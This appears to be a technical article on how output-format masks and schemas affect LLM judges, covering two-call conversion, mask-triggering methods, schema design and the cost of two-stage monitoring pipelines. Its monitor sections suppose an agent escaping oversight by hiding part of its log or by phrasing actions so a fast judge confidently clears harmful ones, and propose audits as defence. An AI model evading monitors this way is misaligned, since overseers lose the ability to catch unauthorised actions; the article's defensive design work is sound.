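In thinking mode, the mask that enforces the output format applies only to the visible answer. vLLM supports this for open models, and Anthropic supports structured outputs on all its models, including those whose thinking developers can't turn off.

Thinking removed most of the format tax in Lee and colleagues' tests, but Reddy and colleagues found a counterexample. A reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 63.2% on MATH-500 when it answered freely and 51.2% when a mask applied to the answer after its thinking. When a second model turned its free draft into JSON, the score was 62.6%. Reddy and colleagues conclude that a mask does harm even at the answer stage. However, the second model may have been better at writing JSON. A one-word verdict also leaves less room for this kind of error than a mathematical answer.

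A more common problem is that the judge produces no reasoning at all, as can happen when Anthropic's models get a simple request or a forced tool call. A developer can instead make the call optional and ask for it in the prompt. When Fan did this with GPT-4o, 70 of 100 replies contained both text and a function call, and accuracy was 57%, about the same as in free text. The weaker GPT-4o-mini mostly didn't call the function, so a developer using a small judge would have to handle many missing verdicts.

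Thinking also counts towards the token limit. A limit that suits a short JSON object may cut off the reply before the verdict.

### Converting free text with a second call

A developer can let the judge answer in free text, then use a second call to convert the answer to the fixed format. In earlier experiments, this recovered most of the accuracy lost to formats, but the second call can change the verdict during conversion.

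In the logs from Tam and colleagues' experiments, where Claude 3 Haiku converted the replies, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) found errors that raised some scores and lowered others, as they report in *Thinking Before Constraining*. On LastLetter, the correct string appeared in 46.8% of Llama-3-8B's replies but in 70.1% of the converted answers, because the converter had removed stray hyphens and spaces. On the medical diagnosis task, the score was only 12%, although 49.1% of the converted answers contained the right diagnosis. The converter had often added a phrase such as "the final answer that matches", which the scorer couldn't parse.

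Reddy and colleagues' method, draft-conditioned constrained decoding, prevents that second kind of error by masking the output of the second call. A model first writes an unconstrained draft. The same model, or a smaller one, then receives the question and the draft and writes the structured answer under a mask. Accuracy averaged 43.5% over six models and four tasks, compared with 32.9% for ordinary constrained decoding. For Qwen2.5-7B, the MATH-500 run took about 13% longer.

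The draft helps little if its length is tightly limited. Llama-3.1-8B scored 28.6% on MATH-500 with ordinary constrained decoding, 29.2% with a draft of up to 256 tokens and 35.0% with one of up to 2,048. When both methods had the same total number of tokens, the draft's advantage fell from 6.4 points to 3.6.

A mask can't ensure that the second call copies the draft's answer correctly. In tests of four models, the final answer was correct for only 73% to 84% of the correct drafts, and for at most 3.3% of the wrong ones. This explains why Qwen2.5-7B's drafts were right 71.4% of the time but its final answers only 52.8%. A verdict such as "B" should be easier to copy than a formula. Still, a developer should compare some drafts with the recorded verdicts, because a copying error otherwise looks like bad judgment.

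If the second call receives the original case as well as the draft, it may judge the case again and reach its own verdict. Giving it only the draft and the list of permitted labels leaves it less opportunity to do so, but the draft then has to name its choice clearly. I expect the narrower input to work better for judges, but none of these studies tested this.

### Switching the mask on partway

Nguyen and colleagues' own method, In-Writing, needs only one call. The model writes freely until it produces a trigger token, such as an opening brace or the marker that ends a reply. The software then masks any token that doesn't fit the schema until the JSON is complete. CRANE also turns on its grammar partway through the output, but it relies on examples that teach the model special markers.

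In-Writing beat the two-call method in 13 of 14 comparisons (two models on seven tasks) and added only about 10 to 20 tokens to a reply. The largest gain was 27 points, for Gemma-2-9B on the diagnosis task, where the converter's extra phrases had probably lowered the baseline. For Llama-3-8B, In-Writing scored 30% on that task, while 49.1% of the converted answers contained the right diagnosis.

The main danger is that the trigger comes too early. Qwen3-1.7B scored 59.0% on GSM8K with In-Writing and 73.8% when it wrote free text that a larger model converted. Small models sometimes write an opening brace in the middle of a calculation, and the mask then forces an answer before they have finished. A judge that quotes code or JSON logs would often set off the mask early in the same way. Using only the end-of-reply marker as the trigger, with a length limit in case the model repeats itself forever,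 avoids the problem.

The same model can also record its own conclusion incorrectly. In one reply, the model concluded the answer was "$52,500" but recorded "52" in the JSON, perhaps because the required form didn't allow a comma. In another, it concluded 0 and recorded 30. Both conclusions were wrong anyway, so the scores didn't change, but a similar error could reverse a judge's verdict.

### One schema, two versions

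Suppose a monitor reads a log and decides whether an agent did something its user had not authorised. A developer might start with this schema:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "step_by_step_reasoning": {"type": "string"},
    "verdict": {"type": "string", "enum": ["Not Harmful", "Harmful"]},
    "confidence": {"type": "integer"}
  },
  "required": ["verdict"],
  "additionalProperties": false
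}
```

A better version would be:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "evidence": {
      "type": "array",
      "items": {"type": "string"},
      "description": "Relevant log lines, copied exactly. May be empty."
    },
    "explanation": {
      "type": "string",
      "description": "Two or three sentences applying the policy."
    },
    "verdict": {
      "type": "string",
      "enum": ["allowed", "violation", "insufficient_evidence"]
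    },
    "missing_evidence": {
      "type": "string",
      "description": "What would settle the case, or an empty string."
    }
  },
  "required": ["evidence", "explanation", "verdict", "missing_evidence"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The poor version lists the reasoning first but marks only the verdict as required, so Anthropic's service would output the verdict first. OpenAI's service, which accepts only schemas that require every field, would reject it. Marking every field as required fixes both problems.

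The "step_by_step_reasoning" field could trigger a refusal, so the better version replaces it with a short explanation, and the judge does any longer deliberation in thinking mode. Exact quotations let a program check that each quoted line appears in the log. The judge can leave the list of quotations empty, because a judge that had to quote something might invent a line.

The new labels start differently from one another, which avoids the distortion that "not" can cause when software masks one token at a time. They are also lowercase and contain no spaces. Anthropic's service doesn't guarantee the capitalisation of labels, so software that checks for exactly "Not Harmful" could miss a valid verdict. The software should ignore case even when the labels are lowercase.

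The "insufficient evidence" verdict lets the monitor answer accurately when part of the log is missing. The prompt should specify when this verdict applies, or the monitor may use it for every difficult case. OpenAI similarly suggests telling the model what to return when the input doesn't fit the schema. The software should hold actions that receive this verdict for review. Otherwise, an agent could escape the monitor by hiding part of its log. The "missing_evidence" field comes after the verdict because it is only there to show the reviewer what to look for.

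The better version drops the confidence field because stated confidence worked badly in Chegini and colleagues' tests at a strict false-alarm limit. Anthropic's service also can't enforce a numerical range, so the monitor could return an out-of-range confidence such as 250.

A schema cannot guarantee that the contents are true. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026) compared prompting with schema enforcement for models that take customers' orders. Enforcement changed the share of replies with the right content by −1.7 to +4.3 percentage points, and only the smallest model's gain was statistically significant. It reduced unsafe acceptances for two of the four models, in one case from 13.3% to 8.3%. The paper recommends checking the contents with a separate program, which for this monitor could search the log for the quoted lines.

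### The cost of two stages

Reasoning about every item may be too expensive, so a developer might run a fast verdict-only judge on all of them and send only the uncertain ones to a reasoning judge. Developers can still use Claude Haiku 5.5 as the fast judge, because Anthropic lets them turn thinking off at all but the two highest effort levels.

The following numbers are assumptions, not measurements:

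- The pipeline judges 100,000 actions a day, of which 100 are harmful.
- Each judge reads 2,000 tokens per action. The fast judge writes 1 token and the reasoning judge writes 1,000, including hidden thinking, which services such as Anthropic's bill as output.
- An output token costs five times as much as an input token, and the reasoning judge's tokens cost five times as much as the fast judge's.
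- The fast judge clears actions that it scores as very unlikely to be harmful and escalates the other 10%.

If one input token for the fast judge costs one unit, the fast judge costs $2{,}000 + 5 = 2{,}005$ units per action. The reasoning judge costs $5 \times (2{,}000 + 5 \times 1{,}000) = 35{,}000$. With an escalation rate $e$, the average cost per action is

$$2{,}005 + 35{,}000\,e.$$

| Pipeline | Calls per day | Output tokens | Cost in units |
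|---|---|---|---|
| Fast judge only | 100,000 | 0.1 million | 200.5 million |
| Reasoning judge only | 100,000 | 100 million | 3,500 million |
| Two stages, 10% escalated | 110,000 | 10.1 million | 550.5 million |
| Two stages, 30% escalated | 130,000 | 30.1 million | 1,250.5 million |

At a 10% escalation rate, the two-stage pipeline costs about 16% as much as using reasoning on every item. If the price per token were the same for both judges, it would cost about 39% as much, so part of the saving comes from using a cheaper model.

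The saving is worthwhile only if the fast judge escalates the harmful actions. Suppose the reasoning judge catches 90% of the harmful actions it reviews. If the fast judge escalates 80 of 100 harmful actions, the pipeline catches 72. The other 20 never reach the reasoning judge, so improving that judge can't help catch them.

Suppose an agent learns to describe its actions in a way that makes the fast judge confidently wrong, and 60 harmful actions get through as "very unlikely to be harmful". The pipeline then catches only 36. The operator would see almost no change, because 40 fewer escalations out of 10,000 is within ordinary variation. Escalating 20% of actions would help with borderline cases, but not with harmful actions that the fast judge scores close to zero.

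A random audit can reveal the problem. Sending 1% of the cleared actions to the reasoning judge adds about 900 calls a day and raises the cost by about 6%. With 60 confident misses a day, the audit would find about four a week. If the reasoning judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions, there would also be about 63 false alarms a week, so people would have to review the flagged actions. The audit is slow, but without it the operator might never learn about the misses.

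An action should go to the reasoning judge, whatever its score, if the fast judge would have begun with an explanation instead of a label.

### What to record

Other people can check a judge's results only if the pipeline records how it obtained each verdict.

| What to record | Details |
|---|---|
| Readout | Printed label, likeliest first token or average score, and any threshold |
| Order of fields | The order in the actual output, since a service may rearrange the schema |
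| Missing verdicts | Separate counts of parse failures, refusals and cut-off replies, and how the software scored them |
| Forced verdicts | The share of items where software chose a label although the judge would have begun with something else |
| Reasoning | Whether the judge reasoned about each item, how many tokens it used, and whether the log has the full text, a summary or nothing |
| Conversion | The original free text beside the recorded verdict, and how often a check found a mismatch |
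| Escalation | The share of items escalated and the results of random audits |

According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a refusal arrives as a successful response, even in a batch, so software that counts only errors won't detect it. This matters especially for monitors, because a log of a cyberattack is more likely to trigger a refusal than a harmless log, and dropping refused items could remove many of the harmful ones. If the software retries refused items on another model, it should record which model gave the verdict.

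Developers also have to decide before a run whether to keep the reasoning, because newer Claude models return empty thinking blocks unless the developer requests a summary. Even when the blocks are empty, an auditor can tell whether the judge did any thinking, because a reply has no block if the judge skipped thinking. The auditor can then compare the accuracy of verdicts made with and without thinking.
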